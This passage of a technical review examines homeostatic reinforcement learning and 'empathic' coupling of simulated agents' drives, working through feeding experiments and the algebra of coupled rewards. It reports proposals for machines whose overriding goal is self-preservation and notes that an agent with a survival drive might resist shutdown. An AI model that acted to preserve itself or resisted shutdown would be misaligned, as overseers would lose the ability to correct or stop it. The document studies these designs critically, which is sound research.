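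One of its formulas subtracts the bodily cost from the reward for an assigned task. With any fixed weight on that cost, a large enough task reward can still make up for internal instability, which Candia-Rivera hopes the formula will prevent. The complete design therefore gives bodily stability priority by making it a strict limit on what the agent may do.

### Which reward trains best

The first learning agents in this line of work had fairly simple tasks. Yoshida (2018) derived a reward for survival from probability theory. Agents trained with it learned to eat food, avoid poison and keep their internal variables stable, in some cases from visual input.

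In *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis*, Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues (2021) moved on to agents that control their own joints and compared the reward definitions from earlier studies. Defining reward as the difference between successive drives performed best.

Rewarding an agent for reducing its drive and penalising it for the drive itself lead to the same best policies as long as it can't die. But the agent has to find such a policy by trial and error, and some rewards make good actions easier to recognise. Suppose an agent that is 0.3 short of energy eats a meal that leaves it 0.2 short, and then stays at that level. With drive reduction, it receives 0.05 when it eats and nothing afterwards. With the penalty, it receives −0.04 instead of −0.09 on that step and every later one. If γ is 0.99, the meal's benefit adds up to 5, but it arrives over hundreds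 of steps, and the agent has to separate it from the effects of everything else it does.

Learning also depends on the neural network's initial predictions, which are usually returns close to zero. With drive reduction, that prediction is correct for an agent that stays at any constant level. With the penalty, an agent stuck at 0.3 short has a return of −9, which the network must first learn to predict. These differences affect how quickly an agent learns and whether it succeeds in a limited training time, but they do not change the best policy.

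### Feeding a simulated animal

In *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (2024), Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged animal with eight joints to regulate two nutrients, "red" and "blue". Its walled field contained ten balls of each kind of food. Each ball raised one nutrient by 0.1, and in the standard version both nutrients fell by 0.00015 every 0.05-second step. The animal died if either nutrient moved more than 1 from its set point, so if it started with both at their set points, it could survive about five and a half minutes without food.

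The reward was 100 times the fall in the sum of squared deviations, minus small penalties for bad posture and for effort. The animals learned to walk to food and eat it. The designers had not programmed the walking, but the animals learned to stay upright from the posture penalty as well as from hunger.

The purpose of the study was to find out whether such animals would balance their diets as real ones do. Biologists test this by giving an animal a single food with the wrong mixture of nutrients, so it can't get the right amount of both. Suppose the target is 10 units of each nutrient, but the food contains twice as much red as blue. Three common patterns are:

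| Rule | Red eaten | Blue eaten | Where the animal stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest distance | 12 | 6 | As near to the target as the food allows |
| Equal distance | 13.3 | 6.7 | When the excess of red equals the shortage of blue |
| No interaction | 20 | 10 | When it has enough blue, whatever the amount of red |

All three kinds of simulated animal had the same reward but different metabolisms. When the nutrients rose and fell separately, the animals followed the closest-distance rule. When a surplus of one nutrient could replace a shortage of the other, they followed the equal-distance rule. When the body immediately discarded any excess of the red nutrient, they ate to meet only their need for the blue one. Each pattern resembled one that biologists had found in locusts.

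The model shows that one reward can produce several feeding patterns, but it doesn't show that locusts have these metabolisms. The researchers chose the substitution rule because other scientists had already proposed it to explain equal-distance feeding. They averaged results only from animals that survived the 8,000-step tests, which leaves out the worst feeders.

Changing the weights in the drive had a similar effect to changing the metabolism. With equal weights on the two nutrients, the animals followed the closest-distance rule. As the researchers raised the weight on blue to 16 times that on red, the animals let red drift further from its set point and came close to following the no-interaction rule. A designer can therefore adjust the weights to change which need an agent neglects when it can't satisfy both.

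During training, blue balls supplied the blue nutrient, but in the tests every ball contained the same mixture. Simulated animals short of the blue nutrient kept going to the blue balls even when the mixture was mostly red, and ended up with more red than the closest-distance rule predicts. They couldn't correct their expectations because the researchers had switched off learning during the tests.

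### When the food moves

An agent that keeps learning would cope better, but changing a network's weights takes many trials. In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning in Homeostatic Regulation*, Yoshida (2025) tested whether an agent could learn during training how to adapt afterwards with its weights fixed, an approach called meta-reinforcement learning.

The agent had a single energy variable with a set point of 0, and lost 0.05 units of energy on every step. It could rest or choose one of three places to look for food. One place supplied 0.12 units nine times out of ten, and the other two supplied nothing. On each step there was a 1 per cent chance that the food would move. The agent died if its energy went above 1 or below −1, and a test ended after 2,000 steps.

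An agent that chooses at random among the three places gains 0.036 per step on average, so it would starve after about 70 steps. At the right place it gains 0.108 per step on average and needs to eat on slightly fewer than half the steps, so it has a little time to search.

An agent that observed only its current energy survived for long only if the food happened to stay in the place it favoured. A second agent also observed its last action and had a recurrent network, which can carry information between steps. It learned to follow the food and survived longer. It did better still when it could observe its last four energy levels instead of only the latest, probably because a reward depends on the change between two levels.

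Yoshida also tested an agent that received the last reward as a direct input. This agent quickly reached the 2,000-step limit and learned more efficiently than any of the others. So it is slightly more useful for an agent to sense how much better or worse off it has just become than to sense its energy, even though the change can be calculated from the energy. Yoshida suggests that the conscious experience of reward might help people in this way. The experiment supports the claim that the signal is useful, but provides no evidence about consciousness.

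### Curiosity and the satisfied agent

In Yoshida's task, the agent explores in order to eat. But Harlow's monkeys kept taking a puzzle apart without any food reward, which drive reduction still doesn't explain well. *Boredom-Driven Curious Learning by Homeo-Heterostatic Value Gradients* uses Oudeyer and Kaplan's distinction between homeostatic motives, which can be satisfied, and heterostatic ones, which push an agent out of its habitual states. Curiosity seems to be heterostatic, since finding one new thing doesn't remove interest in another.

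Some researchers hope that bodily needs can produce exploration. *Emergence of Implicit World Models from Mortal Agents* proposes homeostasis as an open-ended objective from which active exploration might emerge, and *Unexpected Capability of Homeostasis for Open-ended Learning* claims that agents can keep acquiring skills from bodily motivation alone. Bodily needs could plausibly explain why an agent learns skills that help it survive. They less plausibly explain why a well-fed monkey would work on a puzzle, unless monkeys evolved a separate interest in new things because exploring helped their ancestors survive.

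In their review, Yoshida and colleagues accept curiosity as a separate motive that complements homeostatic reward. Candia-Rivera gives exploration its own module, which has more influence when the body is stable. That arrangement seems more natural, because animals often play when they are safe and fed, and an agent driven only by need would have the least reason to explore then.

An agent at its set point has a reason to act if it looks ahead, which answers the related objection that such an agent has no reason to do anything. No action can bring it an immediate reward, but its body keeps using energy, so it will act before its drive rises far. In *Planning and hierarchical behaviors in homeostatic optimal control* (2025), simulated agents minimised a combination of bodily deviations and a penalty for moving, and they planned ahead when resources were sparse. The objection is stronger against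 preferred ranges, because an agent in the middle of a range incurs no penalty for small losses and so gets no warning from its current penalty until it reaches the edge. This is presumably one reason Candia-Rivera adds a signal for future threats.

Other researchers have extended the idea of a set point beyond the body. Juechems and Summerfield suggest that people set financial goals that work like set points and make money rewarding. As with Harlow's manipulation drive, a person's target for money is hard to measure except by watching how they pursue it. The need for company has better independent support. Yoshida and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues that identified brain circuits that regulate social contact in a region that also regulates hunger and thirst. An agent with such a need would have a reason to seek a partner, but it would gain nothing from the partner's recovery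 unless its drive also included the partner's state.

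## Simulated agents with coupled drives, 2019 to 2026

The idea of adding a partner's needs to an artificial agent's own grew out of a proposal for robots that can be harmed. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) point out that researchers usually define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, without asking whose goals they are. Man and Damasio propose machines whose own overriding goal is self-preservation, pursued through homeostasis, as in animals.

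A metal robot that people charge and repair has little use for signals of danger. Man and Damasio therefore suggest soft bodies with internal sensors, so that a robot could detect a cut in its skin and respond. They expect such a robot to find its own solutions to threats its designers did not foresee.

A robot that protects itself might do so at people's expense, and the two neuroscientists propose empathy as the solution. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* reports their two rules for robots, "Feel good" and "Feel empathy", and their claim that "an obligatory link between its feelings and those of others" would make a feeling robot behave ethically. They had no experiment to support this claim, which assumes that the robot already has genuine feelings. A programmer can build the link without that assumption by making one agent's drive depend on the state of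 another agent's body.

In *Preventing Antisocial Robots* (2023), Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues, including Man and Damasio, argue that existing work on artificial empathy promotes sociopathic behaviour because it deals with recognising and performing emotions but leaves out feeling. They think preventing this requires AI that is both vulnerable and fully empathic. In *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, Crable quotes Damasio as saying that such an AI must act "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself".

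### One food supply, two agents

Man then tested the idea on learning agents with Naoto Yoshida, whose simulated animals had learned to balance their diets. Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, based their simplest task on Frans de Waal's experiments with brown capuchin monkeys. De Waal had found that when a mesh separated two monkeys and only one had food, that monkey would share it.

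In the simulation, the agent with the food is the Possessor and the other is the Partner. Each agent's energy is either High or Low. At each step, an agent that is High and gets no food has a 10 per cent chance of becoming Low, and it then stays Low until it eats. The Possessor can either EAT, which makes its own energy High, or PASS, which makes the Partner's energy High. The Partner can't do anything. If either agent stays Low for ten steps in a row, the episode ends for both. Otherwise it runs for up to 2,000 steps.

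Drive here is −ln P, where P is how desirable a state is. Yoshida and Man set P at 0.95 for High and 0.05 for Low, so an agent's drive is about 0.05 when it is High and 3.00 when it is Low. The reward is the fall in drive, multiplied by a constant. In the coupled versions, the Possessor's drive is

D = D_possessor + w × D_partner

with the coupling weight w at 0.5. The Partner's recovery is therefore worth half as much to the Possessor as its own.

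Yoshida and Man compared four kinds of Possessor:

| Condition | Observes the Partner's energy | Drive includes the Partner's |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| Cognitive | Yes | No |
| Affective | No | Yes |
| Full | Yes | Yes |

The names come from the psychology of empathy, where cognitive empathy means knowing another's state and affective empathy means sharing it. The researchers trained 20 agents in each of the four conditions, all with the same kind of recurrent network.

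Only the affective and full Possessors kept both agents alive for long. Uncoupled Possessors rarely passed food, whether or not they could observe the Partner, and their episodes didn't get longer with training. Without food, a Partner that starts High takes ten steps on average to become Low and ten more to end the episode, while one that starts Low lasts only ten on average. Since starting states are random, these episodes would have averaged roughly 15 steps.

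### Feeding a partner one can't see

One can also calculate from the rules what a coupled Possessor should do. The table shows its expected coupled drive after each action when w is 0.5.

| Possessor and Partner before | After EAT | After PASS |
|---|---|---|
| High, High | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| High, Low | 1.55 | 0.37 |
| Low, High | 0.22 | 3.02 |
| Low, Low | 1.55 | 3.02 |

Lower is better, so a Possessor that observes both energy levels should pass food only when its own level is High and the Partner's is Low. When both are High, the Possessor should eat, because both agents are equally likely to become Low if unfed, and the Possessor's own hunger counts double.

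The affective Possessor doesn't know which row it is in. Looking one step ahead, a Possessor whose own energy is High does better to pass the food if the chance that the Partner is Low is above about 11 per cent. That chance is 10 per cent when the Partner has gone one step without food and 19 per cent after two. A Possessor with a memory should therefore pass food about every third step, and roughly four of every five meals would go to a Partner that didn't need one.

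Trained affective Possessors passed food often and gave the Partner more than it needed, while trained full Possessors passed it more selectively, when the Partner was Low. The excess does the Partner no harm in this task because its energy can't go above High, but the Possessor risks becoming Low each time it passes food.

### A corridor and a field

In two further tasks, the agents had to move, and a continuous energy level with a set point of 0 replaced High and Low. Drive was the square of the energy level, and the episode ended if either agent's energy level went above 1 or below −1.

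In the grid task, the Partner sits at the left end of a row of five positions and the food is at the right end. The Possessor has to pick up food, carry it across and hand it over. Each meal adds 0.1 to an agent's energy, and each agent uses 0.003 per step. The Partner therefore needs a meal about every 33 steps, and a round trip to deliver it takes ten, so the Possessor has plenty of time. The trip takes no extra energy, because the Possessor uses the same amount whether it walks or stands still.

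As in the first task, only coupled Possessors learned to deliver food. This time, too much food could hurt the Partner by raising its energy above the set point. Affective Possessors fed the Partner at widely varying energy levels, and its drive varied much more than under a full Possessor. A Possessor with a memory could in principle count the steps since its last delivery, but it would not know what energy level to count from.

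In the field task, both agents move around a two-dimensional space and find food, which they can eat or pass on. An agent whose energy falls below −0.7 can't move and depends on its partner for food. Accidents can also drop an agent's energy to −0.7 at once. In one example from Yoshida and Man, an affective agent collects food and brings it to its immobile partner, which can then move again.

Of the three tasks, only the field has bodies that are vulnerable in Yoshida and Man's sense: a body in poor condition is less able to look after itself, which can worsen its condition further. In the grid, a Possessor at −0.9 walks as well as one at 0. Coupling produced helping in both the grid and the food-sharing task, so helping evidently doesn't depend on that kind of vulnerability, although the 2023 argument for artificial empathy presents vulnerability and empathy as belonging together.

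### Reading the partner's expression

In these experiments, the program gave the Possessor its partner's exact energy level, either as an observation or as part of the reward. Animals have to judge another's hunger or pain from what they see and hear. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, added a way for the Possessor to learn to make such judgments.

Both agents have the same encoder, a fixed network that turns an agent's internal state into an expression, a list of five numbers that the other agent can observe. The encoder's weights are random, so the expressions don't resemble faces or cries. A second network, the self-decoder, learns to estimate an agent's energy level from its expression. The Possessor has access to its own energy level and expression, so it can train the self-decoder by comparing the estimates from its own expressions with the true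 levels. It then applies the decoder to the Partner's expression and uses the result to calculate the Partner's drive.

The method assumes that the two agents express the same state in the same way. This is true here by design, but it would need separate evidence for a robot and a person. The method also trains the decoder only on states the Possessor has been in, so a Possessor that always keeps itself well fed gets little practice with expressions of severe hunger, which are the ones it most needs to recognise.

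Yoshida and Man tested the decoder in the food-sharing and grid tasks. Coupled Possessors again learned to help, but cognitive ones did not. In the grid task, they also measured how long the pair survived when the decoder kept its random starting weights. The table gives the average number of steps survived, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Condition | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
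|---|---|---|
| Cognitive, observes the expression | 356 ± 29 | 368 ± 31 |
| Cognitive, observes the decoded state | 342 ± 36 | 295 ± 26 |
| Affective | 2,147 ± 558 | 1,628 ± 795 |
| Full, observes the expression | 2,625 ± 499 | 1,125 ± 802 |
| Full, observes the decoded state | 2,812 ± 368 | 1,182 ± 791 |

A Partner that starts at its set point and never eats lasts 333 steps, so survival in the cognitive condition is about what one would expect if the Possessor brought no food. Training the decoder more than doubled survival in the full condition. In the affective condition, the intervals overlap so much that training may have made no difference.

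Surprisingly, pairs with coupled Possessors and untrained decoders survived three to five times as long as the cognitive pairs, although there was no reason to expect the decoders' estimates of the Partner's energy to be accurate. Yoshida and Man did not see this in the food-sharing task. They suggest that it is related to the grid's continuous energy levels, and leave the explanation to further experiments.

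One possible explanation is that an untrained decoder still consistently converts each energy level into some estimate, which the Possessor tries to keep close to zero. If the estimate is closest to zero when the Partner's energy is, for example, −0.4, the Possessor will hold the Partner at that level, hungry but alive. If it is closest to zero at a level outside the safe range, the Partner will die. Because this level would vary by chance between runs, the explanation would also account for the wide intervals for untrained decoders. Recording the Partner's average energy in each run would test this, because successful runs should settle at different levels.

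If the explanation is right, the survival figures are a poor measure of whether an agent has learned its partner's needs. The range from −1 to 1 is so wide that a Possessor can pursue a badly wrong set point for its partner and still keep the partner alive for a long time.

### An agent one can take apart

One can't tell from a trained network why it chose an action. Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, repeated the comparison with a controller that follows hand-written rules and doesn't learn, so that one can inspect each step that leads to an action.

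The actor's distress is its shortfall below its set point. A surplus counts as no distress, unlike in the models with squared deviations. Sanyal writes the coupling weight as λ and adds the partner's distress to the actor's own:

coupled distress = own distress + λ × partner's distress

Coupled distress lowers the energy level the actor predicts for itself. It also affects two internal variables, valence (how good or bad the actor's condition is) and arousal. A planner chooses an action by simulating the possible action sequences and scoring each one by the actor's own predicted variables. The score has no separate term for the partner's welfare. Sanyal considers this an important difference from rewarding the actor for helping, though how much it matters is open to question.

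In the one-step task, the actor has an energy of 0.55 and one item of food, and its partner has an energy of 0.20. The actor can eat the food, pass it or do nothing. It switches from eating to passing when λ reaches about 0.91, according to an exact calculation. Without coupling, the actor eats and ends at 0.79, while the partner ends at 0.19. With λ at 0.95, the actor passes the food and they end at 0.54 and 0.44, so the actor gives up about as much energy as the partner gains.

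That threshold is much higher than in the food-sharing task, where any w above 0.1 makes it worthwhile to feed a Low partner, even for an agent that looks only one step ahead. The difference is probably partly because distress in Sanyal's model is the shortfall itself, not its square. A meal therefore removes about the same amount of distress from either agent, and the partner's greater hunger adds little to the value of feeding it.

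The breakdown of the score shows how much the threshold depends on Sanyal's other choices. The table gives the score for passing minus the score for eating, so a positive number favours passing. Sanyal calls coupled distress "body-budget error" when it appears in the score.

| Part of the score | No coupling | λ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Valence | −0.500 | −0.100 |
| Arousal | 0.150 | 0.208 |
| Body-budget error | −0.050 | −0.031 |
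| Total | −0.400 | 0.077 |

Even with λ at 0.95, valence and body-budget error still favour eating. The actor passes the food because that leaves it less aroused. Sanyal gave arousal a weight of 1.2 in the score. With the other numbers unchanged, the actor would have eaten at a weight below about 0.76. There is therefore no reason to expect the 0.91 threshold to hold for other controllers or situations.

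### Helping under load

Sanyal's second task resembles the grid. The actor starts in the middle of a corridor with food at the left end, the partner at the right end and a hazard between them. The actor plans ten steps ahead, and the episode lasts 18 steps. An uncoupled actor fetches the food, eats it and then stays put while the partner's energy runs down. A coupled actor carries the food across and hands it over at step nine. The partner's energy then ends at 0.27 instead of 0.02, and the actor's at 0.605 instead of 0.745. Sanyal counts this as a rescue because the partner's energy rises above its starting level, although the partner is still hungry.

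Sanyal then varied λ and the metabolic load, which determines how much energy the agents use and how much they get from food. Under low load, the actor helped at every value of λ tested from 0.25 to 1 but not at 0, so the threshold lies between 0 and 0.25. The actor lost much more by helping when λ was 1 than at the lower values. Under medium and high load, the actor didn't help at any λ.

Sanyal takes this to mean that coupling can motivate help without ensuring that help is possible. The experiment doesn't show whether the actor gives up under higher loads because it can't complete the rescue or because its planner undervalues it. From the starting position, the planning horizon barely reaches the delivery, so the planner counts almost none of the benefit that follows. A run with a longer horizon would show whether this is why the actor gives up.

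To check that coupling caused the help, Sanyal disabled parts of the controller, as a neuroscientist might damage part of an animal's brain. A sham operation, which changed nothing in the controller, did not affect helping. Switching off the coupling necessarily ended helping in both tasks, because this recreates the uncoupled actor. A more informative test left the coupling on but gave it the wrong energy level for the partner. Helping stopped then too, so the actor had been responding to the partner's actual need and not just to an extra source of distress.

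Sanyal ran each condition with 64 random seeds, and within each condition the behaviour was identical across seeds. Nothing in these tasks is random, so the repeated runs confirm that the program works as intended but add no further evidence about coupling.

### Is coupling necessary?

Yoshida and Man conclude in both papers that agents concerned with their own regulation need an additional coupling mechanism before they will help others. Their experiments show less than this, because the tasks give an uncoupled agent no reward for helping. They acknowledge this for the food-sharing task. The Possessor's energy is certain to be High if it eats and may become Low if it passes, so an uncoupled Possessor does best by eating every time. Training could only reproduce this policy or fail to find it.

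In the cognitive condition, observing the Partner's hunger gives an uncoupled Possessor no reason to help. An agent uses an observation if it helps predict the agent's rewards, and the Partner's hunger doesn't affect an uncoupled Possessor's rewards. Sanyal acknowledges this for his own controller, where setting λ to 0 removes the only path from the partner's state to the actor's score. He doesn't rule out that observation could lead to help in a richer system.

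An uncoupled Possessor that always eats has no selfish reason to keep the Partner alive, even though the episode ends for both if the Partner starves. Its drive is constant and its reward is zero at every step, so its total reward is the same over 15 steps as over 2,000. If it received a reward of 1 for every step it survived, it would have a reason to share food without any coupling. With γ at 0.99, the value Yoshida and Man used, its discounted return would be about 14 for 15 steps and about 100 for 2,000.

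In the field task, an uncoupled agent has a small incentive to leave an immobile partner where it is, although the task seems to be a fairer test because each agent may one day need the other to rescue it. Accidents happen only while both agents can move, so a rescue puts the rescuer at risk again. The chance of an accident is 0.0005 per step, and an accident at the set point reduces an agent's reward by 49 units. With γ at 0.99, the rescuer's expected loss is therefore about 2.5 units, unless its partner would rescue it in turn. For comparison, a meal that brings an agent from −0.1 to its set point yields 1 unit.

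### Care as a way to stay alive

Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, again including Damasio, argue in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) that an agent could come to care for others without a designer adding their needs to its drive. They begin with an agent that can die and whose body wears down unless it acts. To survive for long in an unpredictable world, it has to keep many courses of action open. They describe this in terms of *empowerment*, a measure of how much an agent's actions can influence what happens next, which falls to zero when the agent dies.

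Other agents can expand or limit what an agent can do. A healthy partner may share food or information, or help it do things neither could do alone. An agent that looks far enough ahead therefore has a reason to protect its partner's health and freedom of action, even if doing so leaves it worse off at first. Christov-Moore and colleagues add that the boundary between an agent and the world is not fixed, so an agent may come to treat anything it can reliably predict and coordinate with, including another agent, as part of itself.

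The argument from usefulness is sound within limits, and the simulations with uncoupled agents don't refute it, because the helper in them never benefits from the partner's recovery. But the argument gives an agent no reason to help a partner that can't be useful to it. The Partner in the food-sharing task has no actions, so it can never be of use to the Possessor, and an agent that helps only useful partners would let it starve. Christov-Moore and colleagues open their paper with eldercare as a setting that needs caring machines, but many of the people such a machine looked after could do little to keep it running.

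The argument about the boundaries of the self is harder to assess. It is meant to explain how an agent could care for another without depending on a return. A reliable tool is also predictable and easy to coordinate with, yet people replace their tools when better ones come along. The argument would need something more to explain why an agent that treats its partner as an extension of itself would protect the partner's interests and not just its usefulness. The authors propose a framework for studying these questions and report no simulations of their own. They also acknowledge that an agent with a drive to survive might resist being shut down.

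A modified field task could test the first half of their argument. In this version, accidents would strike a healthy agent whether or not its partner could move, and one agent's death would not end the other's episode. A partner able to carry food would then be worth up to about 2.5 units of reward, provided it helped in return. If uncoupled agents learned to rescue each other under these rules, coupling would not be necessary for helping in general. If they didn't, researchers would still have to check whether the agents had failed to discover the benefit, which is rare and delayed.

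### The pet behind the fence

Christov-Moore and colleagues cite a simulation from *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) as evidence that helping can arise without an explicit concern for others. The agents try to make their future as varied as possible by taking many different actions and, depending on a weight called β, passing through many different states. They have no set points and receive no reward for food or survival, but they avoid death because nothing varies afterwards.

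One such agent shares an arena with a pet that moves at random. The agent can visit a lever in one corner to open or close a fence that blocks only the pet. When β is 0, only the variety of the agent's own actions counts, so it leaves the fence open about half the time, and the pet spends most of its time on the side where it started. As β rises, the fence stays open longer, until at a β of 1 it is open nearly all the time. The pet can then roam, but the agent gives up some variety in its own actions because it no longer works the lever both ways.

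The agent tries to increase variety in the state, which includes the pet's location. A pet that roams produces more variety than a confined one, so the agent's objective directly favours letting it out. Christov-Moore and colleagues call this behaviour proto-altruistic and point out that the agent has no explicit objective about others. But by including the pet's location in the state and setting β above 0, the designers achieved the same effect as adding a separate term for the pet.

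The two ends of the β scale correspond closely to Yoshida and Man's conditions. With β at 0, the pet's location is still part of the agent's state but doesn't affect its objective, and the agent doesn't favour the pet's freedom. This is the cognitive condition in another form. With β at 1, the pet's movements count towards the objective, and the agent opens the fence. The study therefore supports a broader version of the claim about coupling, that another's state has to affect the agent's objective, and that adding a drive is one of several ways to achieve this.

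The agent's behavior also depends on how the other's state enters its reward. The agent in this study values the pet's movement and has no information about the pet's needs. It would leave the fence open even if the pet were safer behind it, and it would gain nothing by feeding a pet too weak to move unless the food got it moving again.

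## What the coupled reward pays an agent to do

The agents in these simulations had few ways to earn reward. A coupled Possessor could feed its Partner or neglect it, but it couldn't send the Partner away or stop the Partner's hunger from counting toward its own reward. An agent in a richer setting might be able to do both, so a designer needs to know which acts the formula would reward. Results below without a cited source follow algebraically from the published formulas, and no experiment has tested them.

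Here x is the agent's shortfall below its own set point and y is the partner's. Unless stated otherwise, the coupling weight w is 0.5 and a meal supplies 0.1.

### A second drive or a shared root

Yoshida and Man compute a separate drive for each agent and add them. With squared deviations, the coupled drive is

D = x² + wy²

In the first version of their work, Yoshida and Man describe the addition as a "coupling term in the individual's reward function". *Empathy in Bimatrix Games* (2017) traces the same device in economics to an 1880s proposal that each player maximises a weighted average of both players' payoffs. A coupling weight of 0.5 corresponds to weights in that average of two thirds for oneself and one third for the other.

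A designer could instead treat the partner's energy as one more variable in the agent's own body and put it under the root in Keramati and Gutkin's formula. In the simplest version, the drive is

D = √(x² + wy²)

A square root rises whenever the number under it rises, so both drives always give the same ranking of two outcomes that are certain. An agent choosing a single act would make the same choice with either drive, but the size of the reward would differ.

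| One meal of 0.1 | Added drives | Shared root |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 0.3 short eats, partner at its set point | 0.050 | 0.100 |
| Agent 0.3 short eats, partner 0.6 short | 0.050 | 0.051 |
| Partner 0.6 short eats, agent at its set point | 0.055 | 0.071 |
| Partner 0.6 short eats, agent 0.6 short | 0.055 | 0.038 |

If the two agents' drives are added, neither agent's need affects the reward for relieving the other's. If their needs are combined under a shared root, a hungry partner halves the reward the agent gets from its own meal, and the agent's own hunger makes helping less rewarding. Keramati and Gutkin wanted this effect between hunger and thirst in one body, and the shared root extends it to two.

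The difference affects behaviour once the reward includes some other penalty. Suppose the agent can either carry a meal to the partner, for an effort penalty of 0.05, or stay put. If the partner is 0.6 short, an agent with added drives always carries the meal. An agent with a shared root carries it when well fed, but not when it is 0.6 short itself.

The two drives also lead to different choices under risk. Suppose one treatment is certain to halve both agents' deviations, while another has a 60 per cent chance of removing them and otherwise does nothing. Halving the deviations removes 75 per cent of the added drives but only 50 per cent of the drive with a shared root. The gamble removes 60 per cent of either on average, so an agent with the added drives chooses the certain treatment and an agent with the shared root chooses the gamble. Keramati and Gutkin's preferred exponents, with n larger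 than m, would make the agent with the shared root more cautious, but still less cautious than an agent that used the same power of the deviations without taking the root.

Over several steps, the two agents can prefer different outcomes even when those outcomes are certain. An agent with added drives would rather have both deviations at half size for two steps than at full size for one step and at zero for the next. An agent with a shared root and almost no discounting would be nearly indifferent between the two.

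### An input to the actor's own regulation

Sanyal's controller includes the partner's distress in the equations for the actor's own body, before the score is calculated, and the score has no separate term for the partner's welfare. Sanyal therefore argues that his coupling is "not just a relabeled social reward bonus".

The score makes this hard to accept in full. One of its terms is −0.4 times the body-budget error, which Sanyal's list of symbols defines as the coupled distress. Multiplied out, that term is

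−0.4 × own distress − 0.4λ × partner's distress

The second part has exactly the form of the welfare bonus he wanted to avoid. With λ at 0.95, its weight is 0.38.

This term accounts for only a small part of the coupling's effect. Switching on the coupling raises the score for passing, relative to eating, by 0.477, of which 0.019 comes through body-budget error, 0.058 through arousal and 0.400 through valence. *ReCoN-Ipsundrum* (Sanyal, 2026) describes the original single-agent controller, in which valence measures how close the actor is to its set point. The social version calculates valence from coupled distress and prediction error, so a less hungry partner also improves the actor's valence, which the planner weights most heavily in the score.

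Sanyal also cites the lesions as evidence, because cutting the coupling ended helping and left the planner intact. Setting the weight on an ordinary welfare bonus to zero would have the same result, so the lesion results fit both designs.

Unlike a welfare bonus, his design distorts the actor's estimate of its own energy. In his equations, coupled distress lowers the energy the actor predicts for itself. When its actual energy is higher than predicted, the actor revises its estimate upwards. If its true energy stays constant, the estimate settles above the true value by an amount proportional to the coupled distress. A hungry partner would therefore make the actor overestimate how well fed it is, which might lead it to neglect itself.

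Another possible difference is that an added drive changes as soon as the partner recovers, whereas in the social version the partner's distress might go on affecting the actor. In one test of the original controller, Sanyal made the actor touch a hazard once and then removed the hazard. The version with valence and arousal went on planning cautious moves for 90 steps, compared with 5 for the version without them. One could test for a similar after-effect in the social version by making the partner hungry, feeding it at once and watching what the actor does next. In the food-sharing task, at least, the recurrent loop that maintains such after-effects contributed nothing to the choice between eating and passing.

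Sanyal is therefore right that the partner's state takes a different route, which may have consequences of its own. But the actor still scores better when the partner is less distressed, so the problems below can arise in his design as well as in the other two, though to different degrees.

### What the agent minimises

By Keramati and Gutkin's equivalence theorem, an agent that maximises its discounted *empathic reward*, meaning the reduction in coupled drive, also minimises the discounted sum of

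own drive + w × partner's drive

over all later steps.

A coupled agent is thus better off when its partner stays well than when the partner falls ill and the agent cures it, even though only the cure brings a positive reward. If the agent can foresee a shortage, it has a reason to feed the partner beforehand, just as Keramati and Gutkin's agent warms up before the cold arrives.

Discounting also makes a distant partner count for less. Suppose food would give the partner lasting relief but takes time to deliver. At Yoshida and Man's discount factor of 0.99, relief ten steps away has an effective weight of about 0.45 instead of 0.5, and relief 100 steps away has a weight of about 0.18. The agent's choices therefore depend on w and γ together, even if the designer intended a fixed concern for the partner.

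### When the agent gives food away

With added squared deviations, eating a meal of size k reduces the coupled drive by k(2x − k). Passing it reduces the drive by wk(2y − k). Passing is better if

w(2y − k) > 2x − k

With w at 0.5 and k at 0.1, this becomes

y > 2x − 0.05

An agent that is 0.3 short therefore gives its meal away only if the partner is more than 0.55 short. At exactly 0.55, eating the meal and giving it away earn the same reward, 0.05. Giving it away earns more than leaving it uneaten only if the partner is more than 0.05 short, because the meal would turn a smaller shortfall into a surplus larger than that shortfall.

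The threshold depends strongly on the coupling weight:

| Agent's own shortfall | Partner's threshold, w = 0.25 | w = 0.5 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 1.05 | 0.55 | 0.30 |

In Yoshida and Man's grid and field tasks, an agent dies at a shortfall of 1. With w at 0.25, an agent that was 0.3 short and looked only one step ahead would never give up its meal, because its partner would die before reaching the threshold for giving it up. This may not matter if food is plentiful, since the agent can eat first and pass on the next meal, but when food is scarce, keeping the meal can determine which agent survives.

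Larger meals make the agent more generous. If a meal supplies 0.3, an agent that is 0.3 short will pass it to a partner more than 0.45 short, because the last part of the meal would do the agent little good. If the agent can divide the food finely, it shares until its own shortfall is half the partner's. If the food leaves them 0.3 short in total, the agent ends up 0.1 short and the partner 0.2 short.

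All this depends on squaring the deviation. If drive is instead the absolute deviation, every full meal that a hungry agent eats reduces its own drive by 0.1. The same meal reduces the partner's share of the coupled drive by only 0.05, however close the partner is to starving. The agent passes food only when it is less than 0.075 short, because the rest of the meal would then take it past its set point. With any weight above 1 on the partner's drive, the agent gives away every meal that the partner needs in full, even if the agent itself is starving.

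A designer who uses absolute deviations therefore has to choose between an agent that gives away only leftovers and one that may give away everything. Squared deviations allow compromises because the worse-off body gains more from the same meal. That seems closer to what people mean by responding to need, but the curve, as well as the weight, then determines how badly off a partner must be before it gets help.

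### Harming and then curing

An agent rewarded for its partner's recovery might be expected to cause the harm it later repairs. Under the full formula it has no reason to, just as an agent on its own gains nothing by going hungry in order to eat. For each unit it adds to the partner's drive it loses w, and it gets back γw if it restores the partner one step later, a net loss of

(1 − γ)w

A longer delay makes this worse for the agent, because the gain shrinks and the loss doesn't.

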